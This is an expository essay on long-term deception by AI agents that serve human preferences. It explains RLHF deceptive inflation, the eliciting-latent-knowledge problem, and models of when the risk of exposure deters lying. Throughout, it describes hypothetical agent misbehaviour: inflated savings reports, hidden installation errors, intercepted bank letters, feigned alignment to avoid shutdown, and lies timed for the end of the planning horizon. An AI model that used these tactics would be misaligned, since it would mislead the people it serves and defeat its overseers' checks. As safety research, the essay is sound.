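# Long-term deception by AI agents that serve human preferences, and whether preference-based designs can rule it out

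## What does it mean for an AI agent to deceive the person it serves?

An AI agent deceives the person it serves when it causes or maintains a false belief in that person and does better on its own objective as a result. AI safety researchers study this problem because developers train and evaluate many AI systems by what people prefer, report or believe. Such a system can raise its score either by producing better results or by making the results look better than they are.

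An agent might manage a person's savings and also write every report the person reads about them. In January the person gives it $100,000. Its trades lose $10,000 in the first month, but it reports a balance of $105,000. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) mentions a similar case, in which an AI system manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that they are growing. The paper leaves this case out of its analysis because its model assumes that what a person sees depends only on the state of the world and never directly on what the agent does. The savings agent breaks that assumption because it writes the reports the person sees. Counting the latest report as part of the state of the world repairs the model and keeps most of the notation.

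### State, belief and return

The *state* is how the world is at a given moment, whether or not anyone sees it. At the end of January, the state s₁ includes a balance of 90,000 and a report with a different number on it. The *observation* o₁ is what the person sees of the state, which here is only the report. The *belief* b₁ is the set of probabilities the person assigns to possible states, based on the observations so far. Suppose they assign 90 per cent to the report being right and 10 per cent to a loss of 10,000.

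*Reward*, written R(s), is a number for how good a state is for the person. In this example it can be the month's gain or loss in thousands of dollars, so R(s₁) = −10. The *return* is the total reward of a whole sequence of states:

G = R(s₁) + R(s₂) + … + R(s_T)

Here T is the *planning horizon*, the number of future steps whose reward the agent counts when it chooses an action. (Lang and colleagues include a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.) A *policy*, π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. For the savings agent, an action covers both what to trade and what to write. A policy's score, J(π), is its average return.

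After one month the person expects a return of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−10) = 3.5, while the true return is −10. Lang and colleagues call the difference, here 13.5, the overestimation error. They define *deceptive inflation* as a policy having a larger average overestimation error than some reference policy while also looking better to the person. They prove that, under certain conditions, training on human feedback can reward this behavior.

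### What counts as deception

A wrong figure in a report is not necessarily deception, because the agent may have misread a data feed. Definitions differ on what deception requires besides a false statement.

The one that stays closest to ordinary usage rests on intention. Ward, Toni and colleagues proposed it in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), and Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate it. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if three conditions hold:

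1. S intentionally causes T's decision or action.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe that φ is true.

Intention and belief are both defined here by behaviour, so applying the definitions doesn't require finding a mind inside the machine. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. In the case of the savings agent, suppose the client were certain to leave the money in the fund whatever the report contained. If an honest report would then have served the agent's objective equally well, the agent gave the false one to keep the client invested. To believe φ is to act as though φ were true, and to be disposed to act differently on seeing that it was false. A client who keeps the money in the fund, but would have withdrawn it on seeing 90,000, believes the report in this sense. An agent that writes 105,000 while sizing its trades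 to an account of 90,000 does not believe the report. A report can meet all three conditions for deception without containing a lie, for example by accurately describing the one holding that rose and omitting the rest.

The test is hard to apply to real systems. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) borrow a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without understanding what its owner thinks. A poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes, and Smith and colleagues call only this last kind strategic deception. Language models are hard to place on the scale. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of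 certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the model's written summaries. The model came to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. That could be a plan to get past the monitor or just a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues would guess habit, because the training was so narrow, but think that only further investigation could tell.

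For the savings agent, the corresponding experiment would vary what the client can check. If the agent reports honestly to clients who can see their accounts online but inflates the balance for those who can't, it is responding to what clients can find out. An agent that writes cheerful reports to every client may just have learned to write in that style.

In the survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) define deception functionally, without reference to intention. An agent sends a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if the action brings the agent an actual or potential gain, the action is a rational response to the belief, and the belief does not match the agent's own. Chen and colleagues add that the receiver's belief may happen to be true, although elsewhere in the survey they describe it as false. If the fund gained money, but the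 savings agent miscalculates a loss and reports a gain to keep the account, the report is deceptive under their formal condition but not under the 2023 definition.

To separate deception from error without appealing to intent, Chen and colleagues look for false signals that become more likely as the agent gains more from them, recur in similar situations, and demonstrably change what the receiver does. Errors in the savings reports look like mistakes if they fall on both sides of the true balance, but not if they appear only after bad months and always overstate it. Chen and colleagues use the term *sustained deception* for a series of signals that keeps the receiver's beliefs away from the truth in a way that raises or could raise the agent's gain. Twelve false monthly reports would qualify, and so might twelve accurate ones that leave out the same losing investment.

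A further approach starts from what the exchange costs the listener. In Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, the example is a seller, Sam, who describes a house to Luca, who must decide whether to sign up for a viewing. Sam deceives Luca if Luca would have done better by never hearing from Sam and acting on prior beliefs. The measure is the listener's regret:

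regret = (expected reward when acting on prior beliefs) − (expected reward after the messages)

A positive value means the speaker deceived the listener, and a negative value means the speaker helped. The reward can represent practical results, the accuracy of the listener's beliefs, or a mixture of the two. One advantage of this measure is that it does not depend on whether each sentence is literally true, since a true sentence can mislead and a slightly false one can correct a listener's error.

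In the same paper, fifty people rated how deceptive the speaker was in conversations about a house sale, in a nutrition consultation and in small talk between colleagues. For the house sale, their ratings correlated at 0.34 with the loss in practical results, 0.67 with the damage to beliefs, and 0.70 with a weighted combination of the two. The correlation for the combination was only 0.37 for nutrition and 0.48 for small talk. Some of the combination's advantage is unsurprising because a regression supplied its weights. It is more telling that damage to beliefs correlated with the ratings more strongly than practical loss did in all three settings.

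The regret measure has a weakness for an agent that serves someone over years, because its baseline is silence rather than honesty. A client might be so confident in the fund that, with no reports at all, they would have left their money there until it was gone. False reports then leave this client no worse off than silence would, so regret over results is zero, even though one honest report would have saved most of the money. Philosophers have long disputed whether letting someone continue in a false belief is deception; Chisholm and Feehan argued in 1977 that it can be. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that a version of regret based only on how far a message shifts the listener's beliefs does not distinguish a correction from a deception. They replaced it with *belief misalignment*, the distance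 between what the listener believes after a message and what is true. This measure handles cases like the overconfident client better because it registers the client's false belief, but it also registers errors for which the agent is not responsible.

We can study an agent's objective without settling much of this disagreement. We can ask whether the savings agent's objective scores its false reports above honest ones, regardless of whether the agent plans those reports or has drifted into them through training. An agent has an *incentive to deceive* when its objective scores some deceptive policy above every honest policy.

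Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, develop a related notion of deception for games between an AI system and a human. In their main example, the AI is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with human wishes, and the human cannot see which. The AI earns 1 point for acting according to its type and loses 1 for acting against it. It earns 10 if the human leaves it running and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. An unaligned AI that acts according to its type is shut down and ends with 1 − 10 = −9, while one that behaves helpfully is left running and ends with −1 + 10 = 9. Both types therefore help, so the human learns nothing about the AI's type from its behaviour and leaves running an unaligned AI that they would have shut down if they had seen its type.

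Two of their results are relevant to the savings agent. The first is that no agent can have an incentive to deceive someone about a variable that person observes. The second is that when the AI affects the human's payoff only through the human's own decision, the human does best if the AI is truthful. Their definition also covers an AI that withholds information it has never seen, as the savings agent would if it threw away the bank's letters unopened. A client who can log in to the bank can catch a false balance in a report, so the client's protection depends on whether such a check exists and how long it is likely to take.

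### From short-lived to total deception

*Exposure* is the moment when the person learns that the agent deceived them. If exposure has the same probability p every month, the false belief lasts n months with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the bank also writes to the client occasionally, and p is 0.2. The client's belief in the 105,000 dollars then has about a 7 per cent chance of lasting a year. If the agent has the bank's letters sent to an address it controls, p might fall to 0.01, which would give the belief an 89 per cent chance of lasting a year and a 30 per cent chance of lasting ten years, and if p fell to 0, the deception would never be exposed.

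*Short-lived deception* is a false belief that ordinary evidence is likely to correct within the agent's planning horizon. The same lie can therefore be short-lived for an agent with a long horizon but not for one with a short horizon. With p at 0.2, an agent that plans twelve months ahead faces a 93 per cent chance of exposure within its horizon, compared with 20 per cent for an agent that plans one month ahead.

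In *total deception*, at the far end of the scale, the agent protects the false belief by controlling everything that could correct it. The savings agent would intercept the letters, answer the client's calls in the bank's name, and pay small withdrawals promptly from what is left, so that each payment seems to confirm the stated balance. Most imaginable cases fall somewhere between the two ends. A constant p is also a simplification, because a request to withdraw the whole sum would raise it sharply and the agent can work to lower it. Sustained deception is a broader idea than total deception, because a client who never opens the bank's letters may hold a false belief for years even if the agent does nothing to protect it.

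### Deceptive alignment is a different problem

Discussions of AI risk often use "deception" more narrowly to mean *deceptive alignment*, in which a model feigns good goals during training. The model understands its situation, has some other goal, and produces the outputs its trainers want so that they will leave that goal unchanged or deploy the model. The unaligned AI in the shutdown game comes close to this, since it hides that it is unaligned.

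The essay *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* uses an example to distinguish deception from deceptive alignment. A developer gives an AI system a real bank account and rewards it in training whenever the balance rises. A capable enough system might start sending emails that trick strangers into wiring it money. Those emails are full of deliberate lies, but the system is not deceptively aligned, because it hides no ulterior goal from its trainers and need not even know that it is an AI in training. Estimates of how likely deceptive alignment is differ widely, and the essay cites one of under 1 per cent and another of roughly 25 per cent. The case for expecting ordinary deception is much simpler, because almost any goal that involves people is sometimes easier to reach by misleading them.

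The savings agent doesn't need a hidden goal to deceive its client either. It can do so by pursuing exactly the preferences the client gave it. Suppose the client wants the savings to grow and doesn't want to worry about them. In March the fund drops by 8 per cent, and the agent expects it to recover by summer. The agent can satisfy both wishes by concealing the drop in its report, provided that the client never finds out and has no wish to know the truth for its own sake.

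A *preference-based scheme* is a design in which the agent's objective is to satisfy human preferences, whether people state them or the system learns them. These objectives can be very different. The savings agent might be scored on the client's approval of each report, the client's contentment after thirty years, or the money actually in the account. The question is whether honesty is the agent's best strategy under an objective built from human preferences, and over what time horizon.

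## Why can learning from a person's judgements reward false beliefs?

Developers rarely have a formula for what people want, so they estimate one from people's judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare pairs of an AI system's outputs, and a learning algorithm infers from their choices how much they value each output. Further training steers the system towards outputs with high inferred value. A rater who sees only part of what the system did has to guess the rest, and the system may earn a higher rating by influencing that guess. Lang and colleagues work out when training rewards such influence.

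### From choices to a reward

Write S for a whole sequence of states and G(S) for its return. Suppose first that the rater sees everything. The usual model of RLHF then assumes that the rater prefers S to S′ with probability

P(S over S′) = σ(β(G(S) − G(S′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The positive number β measures how consistently the rater picks the better sequence. With β = 1, the rater picks a sequence that is better by 2 about 88 per cent of the time, and chooses at random between two equally good ones.

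A rater who sees everything gives the algorithm enough information to identify the best policy. Because σ never takes the same value twice, an algorithm that knows the probability that the rater prefers one sequence to another can calculate the difference in their returns. With enough comparisons, it can determine G for every sequence, up to a constant added to all of them. That constant does not affect which policy is best.

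Now suppose the rater sees only O(S), the observations that S produces. The rater forms a belief B(S′ | O(S)), the probability that the true sequence was S′ given those observations, and judges by the expected return under that belief:

G_obs(S) = Σ B(S′ | O(S)) · G(S′), summed over all sequences S′

The rater's choices now follow the same formula with G_obs in place of G. The algorithm, however, still assumes that the rater saw everything. When it works back from the choices, it computes

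(1/β) · log[P(S over S′) / P(S′ over S)] = G_obs(S) − G_obs(S′)

and treats the result as a difference in true return. With unlimited comparisons it recovers G_obs, again up to a constant. Training then maximises J_obs(π), the average of G_obs over the sequences that policy π produces, instead of the true average return J(π). In other words, it maximises how good the agent's work looks to the rater. The derivation requires observations to be deterministic, meaning that a given state always looks the same, although different states may look alike.

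A rater can err in either direction, so Lang and colleagues pair the overestimation error with an underestimation error. For each sequence, these are:

- overestimation error: E⁺(S) = max(0, G_obs(S) − G(S))
- underestimation error: E⁻(S) = max(0, G(S) − G_obs(S))

Averaged over everything a policy does, the errors satisfy

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

### An agent that hides error messages

In the paper's main example, an agent working in a user's terminal has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The rater reads only the log. After installing the driver, the agent can stop, install CUDA with normal logging, or install CUDA with an added instruction that discards error messages.

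The driver is worth 1 point and a working CUDA installation is worth 10. A failed installation loses 5 points, and a further r points if the agent hid the failure. In one of the paper's experiments, r is 1 and the installation succeeds half the time. A rater who finds no mention of CUDA in the log thinks the agent is equally likely to have hidden a failure or to have never tried the installation.

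The rater therefore values a log that doesn't mention CUDA at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. A failure that appears in the log is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and the rater judges it correctly. A hidden failure is really worth −5, but the rater puts it at −2. Hiding a failure thus costs the user 1 and improves the rating by 2. The formulas in the paper give these averages for the three policies:

| After installing the driver | True return J | How it looks, J_obs | Overestimation | Underestimation |
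|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Install CUDA, normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Install CUDA, discard errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Normal logging is best for the user, but training on the ratings selects the policy that discards errors.

This rater already suspects a hidden failure half the time, so they are not especially gullible. If installation is worth attempting, training selects the hiding policy whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 83 per cent here. In simulations with an artificial rater, Lang and colleagues found that the trained agent changed its behaviour exactly at the predicted threshold.

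Making the rater more suspicious does not always fix the problem. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only one time in ten, and the rater is 90 per cent sure that a log without CUDA means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after installing the driver, for a return of 1. But the rater suspects that an agent that stops there is hiding a failure, and so values stopping at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. An open attempt at the CUDA installation has an average return of −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. Training therefore selects the open attempt, even though it will probably fail, because it shows the rater that the agent is hiding nothing.

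### Deceptive inflation, overjustification or both

Discarding the errors is deceptive inflation because, compared with normal logging, it increases the rater's overestimation and looks better. The paper's term for the doomed open attempt is *overjustification*. A policy overjustifies, relative to a reference policy, if it reduces the rater's underestimation but has a lower true return. Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrated both ideas to Filan in episode 33 of the podcast AXRP with a child told to clean the house. The child could sweep the dirt under the furniture, which is deceptive inflation, or keep carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents see the work being done. The second is overjustification because the detour wastes time and disturbs them while they watch television.

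By Theorem 4.5 of the paper, these are the only ways for the training to go wrong. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Observations are deterministic.
- The rater chooses according to the formula above, using expected return under a belief.
- The algorithm has unlimited comparisons and assumes that the rater saw everything.
- The trained policy π_obs maximises J_obs but not J, while the reference policy π* maximises J but not J_obs.

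Relative to π*, the trained policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. The trained policy looks better than π* and is worse, so J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π*) and J(π*) − J(π_obs) are both positive. Adding them and substituting the identity for the two errors gives

[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] > 0

At least one bracket must be positive. If overestimation has risen, the policy shows deceptive inflation, and if underestimation has fallen, it shows overjustification. When the agent discards errors, its work looks better by 1 but is worse by 0.5, so overestimation rises by their sum, 1.5. With the very suspicious rater, the open attempt looks better by 1.9 but is worse by 3.5, so underestimation falls by 5.4.

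The theorem does not require the agent to intend anything or to have a model of the rater. Emmons described the process to Filan as trial and error. If a robot opened the refrigerator door and its owner somehow concluded that it had cleaned the whole house, training would favour opening the door as long as this earned the robot more approval. Leaving out these requirements makes the definition of deception easy to apply to a trained system, but also broader than definitions based on intention, since it can count an agent as deceptive because its rater reasons badly.

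Filan raised an odd consequence of using the truly optimal policy as the reference. That policy might, as a by-product, teach the person things that are very hard to convey. An agent could then count as deceptive merely for failing to teach them too.

The theorem also does not cover some false beliefs. If r were 0, the user would not mind a hidden failure as such, and discarding errors would be as good as normal logging. The rater would still overestimate the result, but the trained policy would be optimal under the true reward, so the theorem would not apply. The same is true of the savings agent if its reward counts only money and a false report changes no trade. Such a lie lowers the true reward only if that reward includes the client's interest in knowing the truth or the harm from the client's mistaken decisions.

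An agent can also have reason to conceal events that it did not cause. In another example from Lang and colleagues, some episodes begin in a bad state by chance. The agent could then take a profitable step, but this would reveal how the episode began. Training on the rater's choices can lead the agent to skip the step, because the record then looks like one from an episode with a better start.

### A rater who knows the policy

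J_obs differs from J in the installation example because the rater has the same belief about a log without CUDA whatever policy the agent follows. Suppose instead that the rater knows the agent's exact policy, knows how the environment responds to each action, and reasons perfectly. If the policy is to discard errors, a log without CUDA can only mean a hidden failure, which the rater correctly values at −5. The rater therefore values the policy at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, its true return. If the policy is to stop after the driver, the rater correctly values the same log at 1.

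Lang and colleagues prove in general that if the rater reasons perfectly, the average judged return equals the true one (J_obs = J). This is because the rater's beliefs, averaged over all the observations a policy produces, match the true probabilities of the sequences. The rater may still misjudge individual sequences, but the errors cancel out.

They call this case unrealistic, and a rater who knew the policy and the environment this well could work out the policy's return without reading any logs.

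A rater with a limited view also cannot always compensate by choosing differently. Suppose an agent has three actions, a, b and c. Action c is the best, but it occasionally leads to a's outcome. Its usual outcome looks identical to b's, so the algorithm must assign those two outcomes the same value whatever answers the rater gives. If that value is higher than the value of a's outcome, training selects b, because b never leads to a's outcome, and if it is lower, training selects a.

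### If the designer models the rater's limited view

The algorithm described so far relies on the false assumption that the rater saw everything. A designer who knew the rater's belief B could build it into the algorithm, which would then search for a return function that explains the rater's choices given what the rater saw.

Theorem 5.2 describes what such an algorithm can learn from unlimited comparisons. Another return function G̃ fits all the rater's choices if and only if

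G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. Its average under the rater's belief must be zero for every series of observations, and it must be possible to obtain it by adding up rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the choices determine the return function up to a constant. If it contains anything else, the choices alone cannot identify the true one.

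Suppose an agent can take three actions, a, b and c. The rater recognises b but can't tell a from c, and thinks them equally likely. If the true rewards are 0 for a, 3 for b and 4 for c, the rater values b at 3 and the unclear observation at (0 + 4)/2 = 2. Rewards of 10 for a, 3 for b and −6 for c produce the same two values, and so the same choices. An agent trained on this second set of rewards would choose a, which is the worst action under the true rewards. More comparisons don't help, because the rater's choices depend on the rewards for a and c only through their average. Lang and colleagues prove that the problem arises whatever the true rewards are.

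The installation example contains the same ambiguity. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent set errors to be discarded, so the ratings determine only an average of the rewards for those two outcomes. A reward function can assign an enormous value to success with errors discarded and still fit the ratings perfectly. In the experiment with the half-suspicious rater, the agent learned to discard errors even though the researchers had given the algorithm the correct model of the rater's belief.

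In a companion example the ambiguity disappears. The agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a numerical package. Normal logging records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks like no attempt at all, while a verbose option prints a long confirmation that the rater dislikes. Standard RLHF fails in both directions:

- When the rater was 90 per cent confident that silence meant success, the agent learned not to install NumPy at all and still received credit for it.
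- When the rater's confidence was 10 per cent, the agent learned to print the confirmation.

Modelling the rater's belief led to normal logging in both cases, which is the best policy. With every log except the silent one, the rater can be certain what happened, and the ratings of those logs together determine the value of stopping after Python. The rating of the silent log then gives the value of a silent success.

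In the four settings the paper reports for the two examples, standard RLHF never found the best policy, and the corrected version found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because their theory predicted an unresolved ambiguity in that setting. They also construct a case where the correction can make things worse, because standard RLHF finds the best action while some of the reward functions that fit the corrected model favour a bad one.

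In practice, raters' beliefs are hard to model, because they differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about the complete state of a complex system. The paper proves that small errors in the designer's model of these beliefs do limited damage if there is no ambiguity. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them, or letting the rater question the agent about what happened, though questioning helps only if the agent answers honestly.

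### Two reporters that give the same answers

The problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* is to train an AI system to report what it knows, including things that its developers cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed it at the Alignment Research Center in 2021. In the example used in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a camera watches a diamond. One AI model, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show, and a second, the reporter, draws on the predictor's internal state to answer people's questions. Training might produce either of two reporters:

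- The *direct translator* reports what the predictor's internal state implies about the world.
- The *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the camera image.

If the diamond is in place and the camera works, the direct translator and the human simulator both answer "yes" when someone asks whether the diamond is still there. If a thief has taken the diamond and hacked the camera to show it in place, the direct translator answers "no" but the human simulator still answers "yes". Developers can only supply reliable training answers for cases that people can judge correctly, and the two reporters agree on those cases, so the training data don't favor the honest one, the direct translator.

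The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that would favour the direct translator. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but it also described a counterexample to each main family of proposals. Three of them show how the difficulty keeps returning:

- **Reward answers that vary.** The human simulator answers identically whenever the camera image is identical, so rewarding variation should work against it. But a reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and pick any story that fits the image.
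- **Reward answers that help another AI.** True answers should be useful to a second model that has to guess the predictor's internal state. But a reporter can pass on the same information in code, through its choice of words or its answers to questions that people can't settle.
- **Penalise sudden changes of answer.** Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt. Once the screen goes up between two frames, the human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator does not. But the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, in which case adding the word "not" is a tiny internal change that stands for a large change in the world.

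These are worst-case arguments. Each describes a conceivable predictor or reporter that would defeat the method, without showing that real training would produce it. Many stem from the worry that imitating a person's conclusions may take less computation than translating the predictor's knowledge, in which case a preference for simple or fast models would favour the reporter that imitates.

### What Friedl and colleagues prove

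Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use *causal influence diagrams*, graphs in which nodes stand for facts about the world, an agent's decisions and its score, and arrows show what influences what. An arrow into a decision means the agent has that information when it decides. In their model, someone asks the agent about a fact Y, and it gives an answer D. An evaluator, who may not see Y, forms a best guess E, and the agent scores 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise.

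An answer is truthful if it matches Y, and honest if it is the value the agent considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman, for example, makes an honest but false call. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information to settle the question. This suggests that rewarding true answers might train an agent to be honest.

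Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. Suppose a software engineer labels programs as correct or faulty and regularly misses one kind of bug. When that bug appears, the agent gets a higher score by answering "correct". Every agent that maximises its score on the training cases must then give answers it does not believe. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an *evaluation simulator*, a generalisation of the human simulator. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the agent cannot predict them and its best guess about the evaluator's answer may still be the truth.

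The paper's main result, Theorem 5.2, concerns evaluators who make no mistakes during training. Suppose the engineer labels every training program correctly but would miss some subtler bugs elsewhere. The goals "say whether the program is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" then have the same best policies throughout training and diverge only on programs with those subtler bugs. If the training method does not favor one agent over another when both do equally well in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

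This goes beyond the result of Lang and colleagues, whose raters misjudge what they see during training. But the theorem shows only that training *may* produce a dishonest agent and doesn't establish how likely this is. The proof is also less surprising than the paper's title suggests, because when two goals fit the training data equally well and nothing else separates them, training could produce either. Real training methods probably do favour some goals, since they tend to find some solutions more easily than others. Whether that favours honesty is an open question, and the argument about computation gives some reason to doubt it. The theorem does rule out a guarantee of honesty from feedback on behaviour alone, unless the evaluator is right everywhere or something else in the training favours the honest agent. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on *interpretability*, the study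 of a model's internal workings.

The assumptions behind these results matter for an agent that acts as well as answers questions. The results assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. If an advanced system used very different concepts, it might be unclear what an honest answer would be. Theorem 5.1 also assumes that an answer does not change anything else that affects the score. The savings agent's reports influence whether the client keeps the money invested, so the theorem does not directly apply to it.

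An evaluator may also be able to observe a fact later that they cannot observe today. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it in 1846. The savings client may be unable to check a balance in January but ask for the money in June. If the agent's training score includes what the client thinks in June, a false report in January can lower that score if the withdrawal exposes it.

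## When does later evidence make a lie unprofitable?

A withdrawal in June can expose the savings agent's false report from January. The prospect of that withdrawal deters the agent in January only if four things happen in order:

1. Evidence arrives that conflicts with the lie, such as a payment smaller than the stated balance.
2. The client believes the evidence and revises their belief about the balance.
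3. The client traces the error to the agent.
4. The agent's objective registers a loss as a result, within its planning horizon.

If any one of these is missing, the lie costs the agent nothing.

### How the check can fail

No evidence arrives if the client lives on another income, never makes a withdrawal and throws the bank's letters away.

Evidence can also arrive without changing the client's mind. Suppose, as before, that the client is 90 per cent sure of the reported 105,000 and gives a 10 per cent chance to a true balance of 90,000. A letter from the bank then states 90,000. If the client thinks the bank would send this letter 99 per cent of the time when the balance is 90,000, and 1 per cent of the time when it is 105,000, the odds in favour of the report fall from 9 to 1 to

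(9 × 0.01) : (1 × 0.99) = 1 : 11

and the client's confidence in the report drops to about 8 per cent. But perhaps the agent warned the client in December that the bank's letters often leave out recent gains. If the client now expects such a letter half the time even when the balance is 105,000, the odds become (9 × 0.5) : 0.99, and the client remains 82 per cent sure of the false figure.

A client who accepts that the account holds 90,000 may still blame the wrong cause. By June, they could easily conclude that the January report was right and the market fell in the spring.

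Finally, the objective may not count the approval an agent loses after it is caught. Suppose an honest report gets 5 points of approval a month, a flattering lie gets 6, and a client who discovers the lie dismisses the agent and gives no more points. If the developer adds up the points over several years, an early dismissal loses the agent many points. If the developer averages the points over the reports that the client rated, the months after a dismissal are not counted, so lying scores 6 and honesty scores 5.

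### A model of the agent's choice

A simple model illustrates how these conditions combine. Scores are measured relative to honesty, which scores 0. A lying agent gains g in each month that begins with the client still deceived. At the end of each such month, the client discovers the deception with probability p, and the agent then loses L in every later month. If the objective is total approval, the figures above give g = 6 − 5 = 1 and L = 5 − 0 = 5.

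Exposure requires all of the first three items on the list, so p is the product of their probabilities. If conflicting evidence arrives in half of all months, convinces the client 80 per cent of the time, and leads them to the agent half the time after that, then p = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2.

In month t the lie is still alive with probability (1 − p)^(t−1), so the agent's average score for that month is

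g(1 − p)^(t−1) − L[1 − (1 − p)^(t−1)] = (g + L)(1 − p)^(t−1) − L

Adding this up over a horizon of H months gives the value of the lie:

V(H) = (g + L) · [1 − (1 − p)^H] / p − H · L

With g = 1, L = 5 and p = 0.2, the lie is worth 1.0 over one month, 0.8 over two and −0.36 over three. If the agent must either lie now or never lie, looking three months ahead is enough to deter it.

Some horizon is always long enough when p and L are both above zero. The first term of V(H) can never exceed (g + L)/p, while H · L grows without limit. The required horizon varies a good deal, however. This table gives the shortest one, in months, at which the lie loses when g = 1:

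| Chance of exposure per month | L = 1 | L = 5 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 17 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 33 | 9 | 3 |

When the penalty L is mild, halving the chance of exposure p roughly doubles the horizon the agent needs for the lie to become unprofitable. If L is 0, exposure only ends the gains, so the lie is profitable at every horizon. The same is true if p is 0, which is the case of total deception.

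Some agents have no fixed horizon but multiply each later month's score by a further discount factor γ, between 0 and 1. Over an endless series of months, such an agent gains from the lie if

g(1 − γ) > γpL

With the same numbers as before, the agent lies if γ is below 0.5, so an agent that values next month at 60 per cent of this month is patient enough to be honest.

The model assumes that the client never blames an honest agent, which favours honesty. Suppose instead that in 5 per cent of months the client wrongly concludes that an honest agent has deceived them, and treats it from then on like a liar. Over three months, honesty then scores −0.74 on average. The lie still scores −0.36 if its chance of exposure stays at 20 per cent, so lying becomes the better choice. Over four months, honesty is better again, scoring −1.45 against −2.29 for the lie. A client who suspects the agent whenever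 the market falls can therefore weaken the agent's reason to be honest.

### Clickbait

A misleading headline is a lie that readers are likely to discover, because the article soon disappoints them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use clickbait to show how a longer horizon can remove a harmful incentive. At each step, a recommender system chooses between ordinary news and clickbait for a user who is either in a normal state or disillusioned with the recommendations. When the user is in the normal state, clickbait earns a higher reward than news, but it also makes the user disillusioned, which lowers later rewards.

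A *myopic agent*, which counts only the immediate reward of each action, gives clickbait to every user who still trusts it. An agent with a longer horizon also counts the later losses, so news becomes the better choice.

Planning further ahead helps only because the objective scores each recommendation by the user's tastes at that step. Carroll and colleagues also consider an objective that scores every recommendation by the user's initial tastes. Before clickbait disappoints them, users prefer it to news, so an agent with this objective serves clickbait throughout, however far ahead it plans, because the user's later disillusionment doesn't affect the score.

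Carroll and colleagues, citing a 2019 account by Chen, report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and they describe the test as successful. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) similarly designed a podcast recommender at Spotify for outcomes that occur over several weeks or months, and in controlled comparisons it performed much better than a conventional approach. They name attribution as one of the main difficulties. When a listener loses interest in April, an algorithm has to determine which of March's recommendations, if any, contributed. These comparisons measured performance, so they don't show whether the recommendations became less misleading.

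### Lies near the end of the horizon

Even a long horizon has a last step, and the agent's objective doesn't include anything that happens after it. In the clickbait example, the best policy over a fixed number of steps is to serve news until the final step and then serve clickbait, because the user becomes disillusioned too late to affect the objective.

The savings agent has the same opportunity if it can choose when to start lying. A lie that begins with k months left is worth V(k), which is highest at k = 1 when p = 0.2. An agent with a twelve-month horizon would report honestly from January to November and lie in December.

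The agent may never tell this last-minute lie if its horizon moves forward with it. Carroll and colleagues distinguish an agent whose task ends after H steps from one that replans at every step, always looking H steps ahead. In the clickbait example, the second kind of agent serves only news if H is more than 1, because every new plan leaves the clickbait for a later step. A savings agent that looks just two months ahead would also keep postponing its lie. Lying now is worth 0.8 and waiting a month to lie is worth 1, so it waits, and next month it faces the same choice.

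Many relationships have a foreseeable end, though. A contract expires, or the client intends to move the money elsewhere, and an agent that knows the date can plan for it.

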